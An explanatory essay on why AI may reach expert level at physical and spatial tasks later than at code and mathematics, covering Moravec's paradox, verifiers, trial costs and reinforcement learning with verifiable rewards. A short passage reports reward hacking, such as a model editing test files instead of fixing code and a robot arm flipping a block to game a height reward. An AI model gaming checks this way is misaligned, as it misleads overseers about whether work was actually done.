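# Why AI May Master Physical and Spatial Tasks Later Than Code and Mathematics

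## What it means to say that physical and spatial skills lag

The lag in physical and spatial skills is the time between AI reaching expert level in fields such as programming and mathematics and reaching it in work with space, objects and machines. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, Karvonen (2025), an AI researcher who has also machined prototype rocket-engine parts, expects a period in which AI automates much office work while many physical jobs change little.

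Test results from late 2026 show the contrast. GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's September release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the test, reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. In November, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *TuringSpace*, gave the same model 125 spatial puzzles in a web browser, such as dragging parked vehicles aside until a red car can drive out. Astra solved 74.1% of them, while three of the researchers, who had not helped build the puzzles, solved 94.1% at about half a minute each.

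The contrast fits Moravec's paradox, the old observation that tasks that are easy for people, such as seeing and moving, are hard for machines, and vice versa. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at outlining cats in photographs only in the 2010s. Whether anyone has tested the paradox as a general rule is in dispute, and *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* says that nobody has.

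### How a model acquires a skill

Astra is a general-purpose model, meaning a large language model that also takes images and was not built for one field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how such models acquire their skills in stages, beginning with pretraining. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections so that it gradually gets better at predicting this material. The process takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. Because the model learns to predict what people have recorded, it learns little of a skill that nobody has recorded.

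In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training program changes the model to favour the attempts that scored well. The cheapest source of scores is a verifier, a program or measurement that automatically determines whether an attempt succeeded. Programming exercises, for example, come with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code gives the right output. The model can write a thousand solutions, the tests can run on all of them in seconds, and training then strengthens whatever led to the ones that passed, without anyone having to read them. Fields without such a check rely on human annotators or a large model to judge the attempts, and *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes the cost of that substitute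 as a strict bottleneck on this kind of training.

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily the task can be checked. Checking is easier, on his account, when people agree on what a good solution is, when each check takes seconds and many can run at once, and when the results closely track the quality of solutions and rank them instead of only passing or failing them. A competition mathematics problem with an answer key meets nearly all of these conditions. Waterproofing a building is hard to check because, as Karvonen notes, the rot from a faulty job may appear years afterwards.

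Transfer is skill gained on some tasks that carries over to tasks the model did not train on. Ding and colleagues trained a small open model on 55,000 worked solutions to their spatial puzzles, and its success rate on new puzzles of the same kinds rose from 1.6% to 33.1%. That gain is ordinary learning, but the model also showed transfer. It improved on seven other benchmarks, including a gain of 9.9 points on questions about videos of real rooms, although it had trained only on synthetic web pages. Skill at ordinary CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from programs, did not seem to transfer to the spatial puzzles. Agents trained on those tests solved almost none of the puzzles, though they differ from the small model in other respects too.

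### Level, date and rate

Someone who says AI "lags" at machining may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The remark may describe a level gap, the difference between AI and human scores on the same tasks at one date. On the browser puzzles, the level gap between Astra and people was 20 points. A level gap depends heavily on the test and the settings. Ding and colleagues ran the models at medium reasoning effort, and when they let Astra use more computation on one of the three sets of puzzles, its score rose to 83.2%. On a different visual test, *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), people scored 96.1% and the best model, the older GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%.

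Saying that physical and spatial skills lag may mean that AI reaches expert level in them later than in fields such as mathematics. Let *T*(mathematics) be the date on which AI first matches human experts in mathematics, and *T*(machining) the date on which it first matches expert machinists. The lag is *T*(machining) − *T*(mathematics), which can be zero or negative. Nobody can measure it until both dates have passed. If AI has reached expert level in only one of the two fields, the time since then gives a minimum for the size of the lag, and any larger figure is a forecast.

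The speaker may instead mean that AI improves more slowly at machining. This claim about rate can be false while the other two are true. Suppose human experts score 90 on two invented tests, one of algebra and one of machining plans. AI starts at 70 in algebra and gains 10 points a year, and it starts at 40 in machining and gains 20 points a year.

| Years from start | AI score, algebra | AI score, machining | Level gap, algebra | Level gap, machining |
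|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 90 | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 95 | 90 | −5 | 0 |

The machining score is lower on every line of the table, but it improves twice as fast throughout, and the lag is half a year. With the same starting scores and a machining rate of 10 points a year, AI would need five years to match the machinists, and the lag would be three years. At 30 points a year, it would need twenty months and would match them four months before it reached the same point in algebra. All three cases start with the same level gap of 50 points, so the starting scores alone don't determine the lag.

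Rates of progress in real fields are hard to compare because the fields lack a common scale. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has tried to provide one by measuring the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) relays METR's finding that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with broadly similar doubling rates in nine benchmark domains. A lag can persist even when two fields progress at the same rate. If AI handles tasks eight times longer in one field than in another, and experts in both fields do work of the same length, the second field trails by three doublings. That is a lag of 21 months for as long as both fields keep doubling every seven months. In general, the lag is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between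 the two lengths.

When AI reaches "expert level" also depends on how reliable it must be. METR counts a task length as reached at 50% reliability. Margondai and colleagues also cite an analysis by Ord, in which the length that AI handles at 80% reliability is roughly a quarter as long. Making up that difference takes two doublings, so at METR's pace AI would reach any given task length about fourteen months later under the stricter standard. A programmer can run faulty code and try again, but a machinist who made errors as often would wreck parts and sometimes machines. If the physical trade demands the higher reliability, AI will reach expert level there later even if its underlying skill is equal.

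Past cases suggest that a large level gap is not a strong reason to doubt that physical skills will arrive soon. Margondai and colleagues find that AI has repeatedly gone from well below experts to their level or above in one to two years. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, specialists scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%, but models passed the specialists within roughly a year. The same paper, published in July 2026, counts ARC-AGI-2 among the more durable human advantages. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles on which models had scored under 5% in 2025, and OpenAI reports that Astra scores 95.0%. But computers can mark all of these tests, and none requires a physical trial. People disagree about whether gaps will close as quickly where marking is slow and trials cost money.

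### Four kinds of task

"Physical and spatial" covers several sorts of work, and there is little reason to expect the same delay in each.

Reasoning about space from images means working out which objects are behind others, how an object would look if it were rotated, or whether a shape fits through an opening. It requires no physical movement. A program can generate unlimited problems of this kind and check the answers, as the browser puzzles show.

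Designing a three-dimensional part usually means producing a parametric CAD (computer-aided design) model, a file that stores the part's shape, editable dimensions and construction steps. The file resembles a computer program, and software can compare the resulting shape with a target. Astra already scores 95.9% on BenchCAD, one benchmark of this work. It is harder to check automatically whether a part will carry its load, or whether a workshop can make it at a sensible price.

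Planning how to make the part is a separate skill. Karvonen asked models for a plan to machine a small brass component on a lathe and a milling machine, a job that most machinists in a small shop would call routine. The best model of April 2025 usually proposed clamping one end of the part in a fixture, cutting some features, then rotating the fixture to drill a hole near the clamped end, in a spot the fixture would have covered. Newer models may well avoid this mistake, but it shows that planning requires picturing the whole setup at every step, including tools and clamps that are not in the finished part.

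Physical tasks also require controlling a body. A robot must produce a stream of movements and correct them as its surroundings respond. Margondai and colleagues cite a 12% success rate on real household tasks from the 2026 edition of the AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University. That figure predates large gains by general-purpose models in robot control between September and November 2026, so it is a poor guide to what robots could do by the end of the year.

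### The lag argument

The case for expecting a delay in all four kinds of task runs as follows.

1. How fast AI improves in a field depends on recorded examples to learn from, verifiers to score attempts, cheap and quick trials, and the effort that developers put in.
2. Code and mathematics have all four in abundance.
3. Physical and spatial fields have little of any of them.
4. Skill does not transfer from code, mathematics and text well enough to make up the difference.

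Therefore AI reaches expert level in physical and spatial fields later than in code and mathematics.

The following sections test these premises against experiments. Even if all four hold, they establish only which skills AI will master first. The delay could be ten months or twenty years, depending on how strongly the resources in the first premise affect the rate of progress and how scarce those resources are in the fields in the third premise.

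There is a good deal of agreement on the first premise. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that progress concentrates where training data and evaluation metrics are rich and stalls where they are thin. Wei emphasizes checking, and says progress has been faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there. Effort differs from the other resources in the list because companies can choose to increase it. A company could decide next month to spend a billion dollars on machining, but if forty years of workshop practice went unrecorded, it cannot change that. Karvonen concedes that models may do badly at physical tasks simply because few people have tried to make them better at those tasks. The more of the delay is due to this neglect, the faster additional spending could end it.

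The third premise rests on how craftsmen work. Software engineers do not write down every thought either, but their work leaves code and a history of every change to it, whereas a machinist's work leaves a metal part. Much of what went into that part is tacit knowledge, which practitioners use but seldom write down because teaching an apprentice at the machine is quicker than documenting each decision. Trials also cost more in machining than in software. Karvonen admits to thousands of dollars of damage while learning the trade and to tens of thousands in lost revenue from slow work, and says that a single mistake can easily cost hundreds of thousands.

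People often call all this "data scarcity", but the phrase can mean a shortage of recorded examples, of recorded actions, or of verifiers, and these shortages do not always occur together. There is plenty of video of people using their hands, for instance, but very little of it includes the forces and joint angles that a robot would need to copy the movements. The premise that verifiers are scarce looks weak for at least some spatial reasoning, since each of the 125 browser puzzles has an automatic checker and takes very few resources to attempt.

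Karvonen does not state the fourth premise outright, but the conclusion depends on it. A model that had learned enough mechanics from books and enough careful reasoning from code might plan a machining job that nobody had recorded, and then the shortage of records would hardly matter. Karvonen does raise the possibility that digital skills could shorten the delay indirectly. AI that is very good at programming and AI research could devise training methods that need far fewer examples, or write simulators in which other models practise. Software already simulates most cutting operations in computer-controlled machining accurately, but Karvonen cautions that many other manufacturing processes have no good simulation.

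## Moravec's argument and whether it was ever tested

The lag argument attributes the order in which AI masters fields to records, verifiers, cheap trials and developers' effort. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an older explanation, based on the human brain, in *Mind Children* (1988), the source of Moravec's paradox. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests and checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible.

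The observation came from laboratory experience. Moravec (1984) recalled in *Robots That Rove* that the earliest AI programs played games and proved theorems nearly as well as people almost from the start. From about 1965, researchers connected computers to cameras and mechanical arms. Their machines were faster and their programs bigger than those used for chess and calculus, but the arm could find and grab a bright block on a dark table only some of the time. The Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot that Moravec worked on, moved a metre at a time and needed about fifteen minutes of computing before each move. It took five hours to cross a large room, which was as long as its batteries lasted.

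### The argument from evolution

Step by step, the argument of *Mind Children* runs like this.

1. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for about a billion years, and the brain does both superbly.
2. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it poorly.
3. People judge how difficult a task is by the effort it costs them.
4. Effort is low wherever the brain is well adapted, so it reveals little about how much processing a task requires.
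5. The more processing a skill requires, the harder it is to build into a machine.

Therefore machines will match people at reasoning before they match them at seeing and moving.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes Moravec's claim that abstract thought is "not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it". His argument also relies on a doubtful assumption, unstated in that passage, that older skills take longer to engineer. Birds had flown for over 100 million years before anyone built an aeroplane, yet engineers needed only a few decades, because an aeroplane does not copy a bird. If a machine can acquire a skill by an easier method than the brain's, the skill's age is a poor guide to how long the engineering will take.

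The book also contains a claim that is in tension with its conclusion. Moravec calls reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and holds that it works only because much older knowledge of seeing and moving supports it. This implies that a machine without that support would reason badly, at least about everyday life, and Moravec accepted this. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) rated the average computer of the day as a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow areas such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. Moravec noted that a medical program of the time might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. So the reasoning Moravec thought easy was limited to narrow fields where someone had already supplied all the relevant facts.

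Others arrived at similar views. In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, tried with Seymour Papert to build a robot that could play with children's blocks. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky recalls that it took hundreds of small programs, and that even a rule like "don't take a block out of the tower to build the tower" was hard to capture. His explanation was that people are least aware of what their minds do best. The roboticist Rodney Brooks remarked that early researchers had equated intelligence with whatever educated scientists like themselves found challenging. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known summary of the idea in *The Language Instinct* (1994): "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

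### How much computing the brain is worth

To connect effort with processing, Moravec needed to estimate how much processing the brain does. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he based the estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand the retina unusually well, and robot-vision programs do a similar job, so comparing the two suggests how many computer instructions it takes to match a given amount of nerve tissue.

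The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching all of it would take 100 trillion instructions a second.

The multiplication is right, but the factor of 100,000 is shaky. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full centimetre square would have a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, making the brain only 30,000 times as large. The retina has to be about half a centimetre on each side to give a factor of 100,000. Scaling by the number of nerve cells gives a different answer. Moravec counts 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of 1,000, which would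 put the brain at one trillion instructions a second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains that his 1988 book scaled by cell count and arrived at ten trillion, and that he later switched to volume because most brain cells are larger than those in the retina. The estimate therefore varies a hundredfold depending on the method. This matters less for a forecast than it seems to, because computers that double in speed every year, as Moravec found them doing in the late 1990s, become 100 times faster in under seven years.

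Moravec used chess to support his estimate of the brain's computing capacity. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, or about 3 trillion instructions a second, which is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brain's capacity to chess, and took the match as support for the estimate. This support is weak because nobody had measured that fraction independently. If a machine ten times slower had won, one three-hundredth would have seemed just as plausible.

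These figures make the argument from evolution more precise. Moravec estimated that the brain can perform 100 trillion instructions a second, but that a person doing arithmetic manages less than one. A computer therefore beats people at arithmetic almost as soon as it works, but needs 3 trillion instructions a second to beat the best human chess players and the full 100 trillion to match what the brain does well. With speeds doubling yearly, the thirtyfold increase from 3 trillion to 100 trillion takes about five years. If computing power were the only obstacle, computers should have matched people at everything else soon after they beat them at chess.

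Moravec argued that human-like robots would have to wait until computing was cheap, because nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to do what any person can do. He expected home computers to reach 100 trillion instructions a second before 2030. That forecast held up well, since by 2025 a graphics card for video games could do about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. But robots did not gain human-like physical skills at the same time. In December 2025, 28 years after Deep Blue's win, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 52% of the time on average at chores such as washing a greasy pan and turning a sock inside out, according to the company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). Robots have improved a good deal since 1997, but cheap computing was evidently not enough by itself to give them those skills.

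The 1998 paper ends by comparing human abilities to a landscape that computing slowly floods, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Moravec expected the water to cover the peaks by about 2048. For him the paradox was part of a forecast that robots were coming, though people now often cite it as a reason to think they are far off. He was partly wrong about the order, since chatbots could hold a fluent conversation, which is a large part of social interaction, well before robots could wash dishes.

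### Four combinations of easy and hard

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that people have repeated the paradox for decades without testing it. In a typical example, Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* (2024) says it has remained "frustratingly true" for nearly forty years. A test would rate a sample of tasks for difficulty to people and to AI, then check whether the tasks that are easier for people tend to be harder for AI. The result would depend on which tasks were in the sample.

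Narayanan points out that a task can be easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, and that AI researchers pay attention to two of the four combinations. They care about tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, such as playing football, because people show that the skill is possible. They also care about tasks that people find hard and machines find easy, such as searching the web, because those are useful. Thousands of tasks are easy for both, like judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses, and programmers solve them daily. Others are hard for both, like picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, and serious researchers mostly leave them alone.

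An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, so that difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for AI. Researchers notice all 50 interesting tasks, which are easy for one and hard for the other, but only 5 of the 25 in each of the other two groups.

| Combination | All tasks | Tasks researchers notice |
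|---|---|---|
| Easy for people, hard for AI | 25 | 25 |
| Hard for people, easy for AI | 25 | 25 |
| Easy for both | 25 | 5 |
| Hard for both | 25 | 5 |
| Correlation | 0 | −0.67 |

For two yes-or-no properties, the correlation is the product of the two matching counts (easy for both, hard for both) minus the product of the two mismatched counts, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals. Of the 60 noticed tasks, 30 are easy for people and 30 are easy for AI, so all four totals are 30 and the divisor is 30 × 30 = 900. The numerator is 5 × 5 − 25 × 25 = −600, which gives a correlation of −0.67. Anyone looking at the noticed tasks would believe in the paradox, because 25 of the 30 that people find easy are hard for AI.

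Selection can even reverse the sign of the correlation between how hard tasks are for people and for AI. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 35 are easy for both, 35 are hard for both, 15 are easy only for people, and 15 are easy only for AI. The correlation is +0.4, so tasks that are hard for people tend to be hard for AI too. If researchers notice all 30 mismatched tasks but only one in five of the others, they see 7, 7, 15 and 15 tasks from the four groups, and the correlation among those is −0.36.

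The examples show that selection alone could produce the pattern, but not that it did, because nobody knows the true counts and it is not even clear how to count. Recognising a cup could be one task or a thousand. Still, the same kind of selection affects many of the tests that people cite as evidence for a lag. Benchmark designers have no use for a test on which people and models both score 100% or both score zero, so they look for problems where the two differ. Benjie Holson, who drew up the list of chores that Physical Intelligence attempted, was looking for everyday actions that would challenge a robot. A level gap on such a test is real, but the test is not a fair sample of what AI can and cannot do.

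A good reply to this objection is to narrow the claim to tasks that people do for a living, weighted by the hours they spend on each. Employers and customers then decide what is in the sample, mostly for reasons unrelated to what interests AI researchers. All four combinations stay in, including the clerk's routine filing and the fund manager's guesses about share prices. Weighting by hours also settles how to count tasks. The claim would then be that AI reaches expert level later in paid work that depends on seeing and handling things than in equally difficult paid work with text and symbols. The months of training a worker needs could serve as a measure of difficulty.

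The sample has to come from a fixed date, though, because people tend to stop being paid for work that machines do easily, as happened to the clerks who once did calculations by hand. A list of today's jobs therefore contains too few tasks that are easy for machines. Someone could instead take the jobs of 1990 and record when AI matched people at each task.

The narrower claim also fits machining better than the paradox does. Operating a lathe takes people years to learn and is also hard for machines, so the slogan that easy things are hard doesn't apply to it.

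### Vision and reasoning since 1988

Narayanan's best example against using the paradox to make forecasts is image recognition, which people once routinely cited in support of it. They stopped after deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, made AI dramatically better at recognising objects around 2012 and 2013. Narayanan adds that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out, but had to wait for graphics processors. In 1991, Moravec listed neural networks among the decade's fads, along with expert systems and fuzzy logic.

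This episode undermines the slogan more than Moravec's theory. If vision had to wait for graphics processors, computing power was the bottleneck, much as Moravec had maintained. He described the same pattern on a small scale in his 1998 paper. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-made rules when computers ran at 10 million instructions a second, and learned from examples once computers passed 100 million. The vision episode does refute the inference that a problem that has been hard for decades will stay hard for years. Narayanan gave the same warning about robotics, calling it false comfort to assume that progress on a hard problem cannot come suddenly, and the gains in robot control in late 2026 have borne that out.

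Narayanan's criticism on reasoning goes back to STRIPS, a planning program from around 1970 that Moravec admired and in 1984 still called unmatched. STRIPS built plans out of simple robot actions, each with conditions that had to hold beforehand and effects that followed. In its most impressive demonstration, a robot called Shakey had to push a block off a platform it could not climb. STRIPS planned for Shakey to find a wedge, push it against the platform and drive up the wedge. Narayanan argues that such programs work only in closed worlds where someone has written down all the rules, and that open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which the paradox counts as hard for computers. This is a fair criticism of people who took chess as proof that reasoning in general is easy for computers, but a weaker one of Moravec, who also counted common sense as hard.

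Some of Narayanan's other remarks are now out of date. His essay, which appeared before GPT-6 Astra, called superhuman reasoning by AI a myth and said that reasoning able to replace human expertise in open-ended domains such as law or scientific research was still very much unsolved. Research mathematics is open-ended in the relevant sense, since nobody can list the available moves in advance, and Astra solves nearly all the problems on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Unlike Deep Blue, Astra is also a general-purpose model, which writes software and solves unfamiliar visual puzzles. The view that machine reasoning works only in closed and narrow domains therefore no longer holds for mathematics or programming, which makes it a poor basis for predictions about law or medicine.

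Narayanan also speculated that abstract reasoning might not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities of animal brains. Moravec's remark about the veneer implies something similar, and in 1991 he expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from robots that first learned to see and move. General-purpose models have since reached expert level in mathematics without a body. A defender of Moravec could reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, which contains some knowledge of the physical world. If so, text can supply much of the support that reasoning needs.

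Narayanan also suggests, without appealing to biology, that AI may reason better where it has verifiers, as in chess, than where it lacks them, as in legal argument. This suggestion has held up better.

### Evolution as inherited training

The evolutionary argument can still hold in another form. *Mind Children* describes a billion years of "experience" stored in the brain, which can easily be read as training data. On this view, a child learns to walk and grasp from few examples because evolution has already done most of the training, whereas a robot starts without any.

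The genome is too small for this inheritance to be a store of recorded experience, however. Moravec notes that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, while the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, each storing perhaps a byte. If the genome holds six billion bits, it is about 130,000 times too small to specify every synapse. The inheritance must be something much more compact, such as the general layout of the brain, a body that is easy to control and a readiness to learn certain things quickly, with experience filling in the rest. Moravec also saw an advantage for machines, because a robot's training can be copied to every other robot, whereas each animal has to learn for itself. People therefore have to make up for the missing inheritance only once.

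Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models for robots, goes further and attributes the paradox to sparse data. Nobody posts instructions on how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone can already do it and nobody can put it into words. An experiment by the company offers some support for this view. Its engineers took a model already trained on many robot tasks and trained it further on each new chore, mostly with under nine hours of recorded examples. They gave the same further training to a model that could interpret images and text but had no earlier robot training. That model completed none of the chores and got 9% of the way through them on average, against 72% for the model with robot training. The earlier training seems to have helped the robot roughly as inheritance helps a child. This is a single comparison on a few chores, by a company whose business depends on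 the idea, but the difference is large.

The two readings make different predictions. If the age of a skill determines how hard it is for machines, recognising faces and objects should have come very late, since animals have done it for hundreds of millions of years, and machining should have come early, since people have worked metal for less than 10,000. If the supply of data determines difficulty, the order should be reversed, because the web is full of labelled photographs and machinists record little of what they do. Image recognition came first, as the data reading predicts. A defender of the evolutionary reading can rightly answer that machining draws on ancient skills of hand and eye, but recognising objects also draws on ancient skills, and machines still learned to do it once the photographs and processors were available.

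## Why code and mathematics advanced first

Programming and mathematics had a stock of recorded work comparable to the labelled photographs used to train image recognition systems. Results could also be checked automatically, each attempt cost almost nothing, and AI companies had a strong interest in progress. These advantages reinforce one another, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

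### Records of expert work

Programmers publish a lot of their code, often with discussions of why they changed it. Mathematicians publish proofs with their intermediate steps, and teachers publish exercises with solutions. This material was already on the web when developers began training models on it.

In reinforcement learning, a few thousand well-chosen problems can matter more than another billion pages of text. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that one stage of training for Alibaba's Qwen model used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers. Each question had to be new to the model and hard but not impossible for it, and the set had to cover many subfields. AI companies recruit people with doctorates in science and mathematics to write such questions, so even the best-documented fields depend partly on data that companies have to pay for.

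A field with good checks can also produce some of the training data it lacks, if models sometimes solve its problems. Once a checker confirms an answer, the reasoning that led to it becomes a worked example for training the next model, as Epoch AI pointed out in an early-2025 essay on reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

### Automatic checks

The simplest check compares a model's final answer with a known one. Unit tests check programs in a similar way. Lean, a programming language, allows a stricter check of mathematical proofs. A person or a model writes a statement and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic.

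In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge wrote that Anthropic's model Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read in a day, yet the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the day after its release. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis and that dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several separately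 written checkers accepted the proof. Mathematicians have yet to work out the ideas in the proof, but a training program would need only the verdict.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs discovered in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen a model try this unless asked to, but he still wrote a new checker with a formal proof of its reliability.

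Unit tests are easier to fool, since a program can pass every test and still be badly written. Patel and AJ note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, sometimes edited the test file instead of fixing its code. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it happens with physical tasks too. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to turn the red block upside down. A person can easily see that this is not stacking, but writing a measurement that rules it out takes some care.

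A task can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives the example of a chemical reaction. It either produces the desired substance or does not, but a chemist has to run it to find out. A program can quickly check whether a poem follows a list of constraints, even though there is no single right poem. Much physical work resembles the chemical reaction. To find out whether a bracket will hold its load, somebody has to make it and load it.

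### The price of a trial

The following illustrative figures compare how long a million trials take when a computer runs each one, when a robot does, and when the attempt is quick but a person has to mark it.

| Kind of trial | Time per trial | Working in parallel | Time for a million trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a short program against its tests | 10 seconds | 1,000 machines | 2.8 hours |
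| A robot attempting a chore | 2 minutes | 10 robots | 139 days, day and night |
| A person marking an answer | 10 minutes | 100 people | 42 weeks of 40 hours |

The robots take 1,200 times as long as the computers because each trial takes 12 times as long and there are one-hundredth as many machines. A company could match the computers' pace with 12,000 robots. Many chores take longer than the two minutes assumed here, and that figure leaves out the time to reset the scene after each attempt.

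The wait matters more because reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds, and the model changes after each batch of attempts. A batch of 8,000 takes 80 seconds on the computers and almost 27 hours on the robots. Researchers testing a new training method could run dozens of rounds an hour with code, but only about one a day with robots.

Programming loses this advantage as the tasks get longer. If each attempt takes five hours, a million attempts on 1,000 machines take 208 days, which is longer than the robots need for their chores. Patel and AJ warned in 2025 that longer tasks slow down the whole training process. Despite the slower trials, AI has kept improving at long software tasks, where programming's other advantages remain. Developers may have bought more machines, or skill from short tasks may have carried over to long ones.

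### Who pays, and why

Toner lists several reasons why AI companies concentrated on mathematics and code. Both fields reward step-by-step thinking, and people find success in them impressive. Coding tools also sell well. The companies already employ expert programmers, who use the tools every day and notice when the output is poor, which gives a lab feedback it could not get on welding. But Toner's main reason is that these fields allow grading at scale. When grading is automatic, the amount of training depends mostly on computing power, which the companies were buying anyway, rather than on how many human graders they can pay and how quickly those graders work.

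Investment is thus partly a result of the other advantages. Early reinforcement learning was also cheap. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, while leading labs often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model. Such a budget would have been affordable in many other fields if there had been a way to score the attempts.

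### Training on verifiable rewards, step by step

The method that DeepSeek used has become the standard example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It goes like this.

1. Developers gather problems that have known answers or tests.
2. The model makes several attempts at one problem, each consisting of its reasoning and a final answer in a marked place.
3. A program extracts the final answer and checks it. As *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines the reward, a match scores 1 and anything else scores 0.
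4. The training program compares each attempt with the others in its group.
5. It then adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, and moves on to other problems.

The comparison in step 4 follows a simple rule, called group-relative because it measures each attempt against its own group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

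If the model makes eight attempts and two succeed, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above the mean and the six failures are 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. For each attempt, the training program changes the model's internal connections in the direction that makes that attempt more probable, in proportion to its advantage, so a negative advantage reverses the direction.

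| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no update |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | no update | none |

When all eight attempts at a problem succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the problem. Qwen's developers therefore wanted questions that were hard but within reach. The method also depends on pretraining for this reason. If a model succeeds a quarter of the time, 90% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 1,250 does, and nearly all of the computation is wasted. In a field with few records to pretrain on, a model may succeed that rarely even if the verifier is perfect.

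An unreliable grader also weakens the method in another way. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the average advantage of a good attempt in a large group as (1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*)/*σ*, where *p* is the share of attempts that are good, *α* is the chance that a good attempt earns the reward, *β* is the chance that a bad one does, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. The paper defines a good attempt as one with sound reasoning, but the algebra applies equally to a grader that makes mistakes. If a quarter of the attempts are good, their average advantage is +1.73 with a perfect grader, +1.31 with a grader that passes 90% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones, and +0.30 with a grader that passes 60% of good attempts and 40% of bad ones. The model still moves in the right direction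 with an unreliable grader, but it needs many more attempts to make the same progress.

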